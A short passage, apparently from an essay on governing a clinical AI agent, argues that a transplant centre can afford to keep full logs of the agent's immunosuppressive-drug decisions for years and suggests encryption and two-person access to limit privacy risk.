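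The storage argument against keeping full logs is also much weaker for a transplant agent than for a whole hospital. Suppose a centre follows 1,000 recipients, and each recipient's monthly review takes 12 model calls, each logged at 100 kilobytes. Full entries would take about 14 gigabytes a year, or 144 gigabytes in ten years, which fits on an ordinary laptop. The centre could therefore keep complete entries for every decision about immunosuppressive drugs until several years after the graft fails or the patient dies, and keep only a sample of entries for the agent's routine background checks.

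Privacy is a better reason than storage cost to be cautious about keeping entries longer, since each extra year is another in which they could be stolen. The centre could encrypt old entries and require two people to open them, only for a named investigation. It should also check occasionally that the keys still work.
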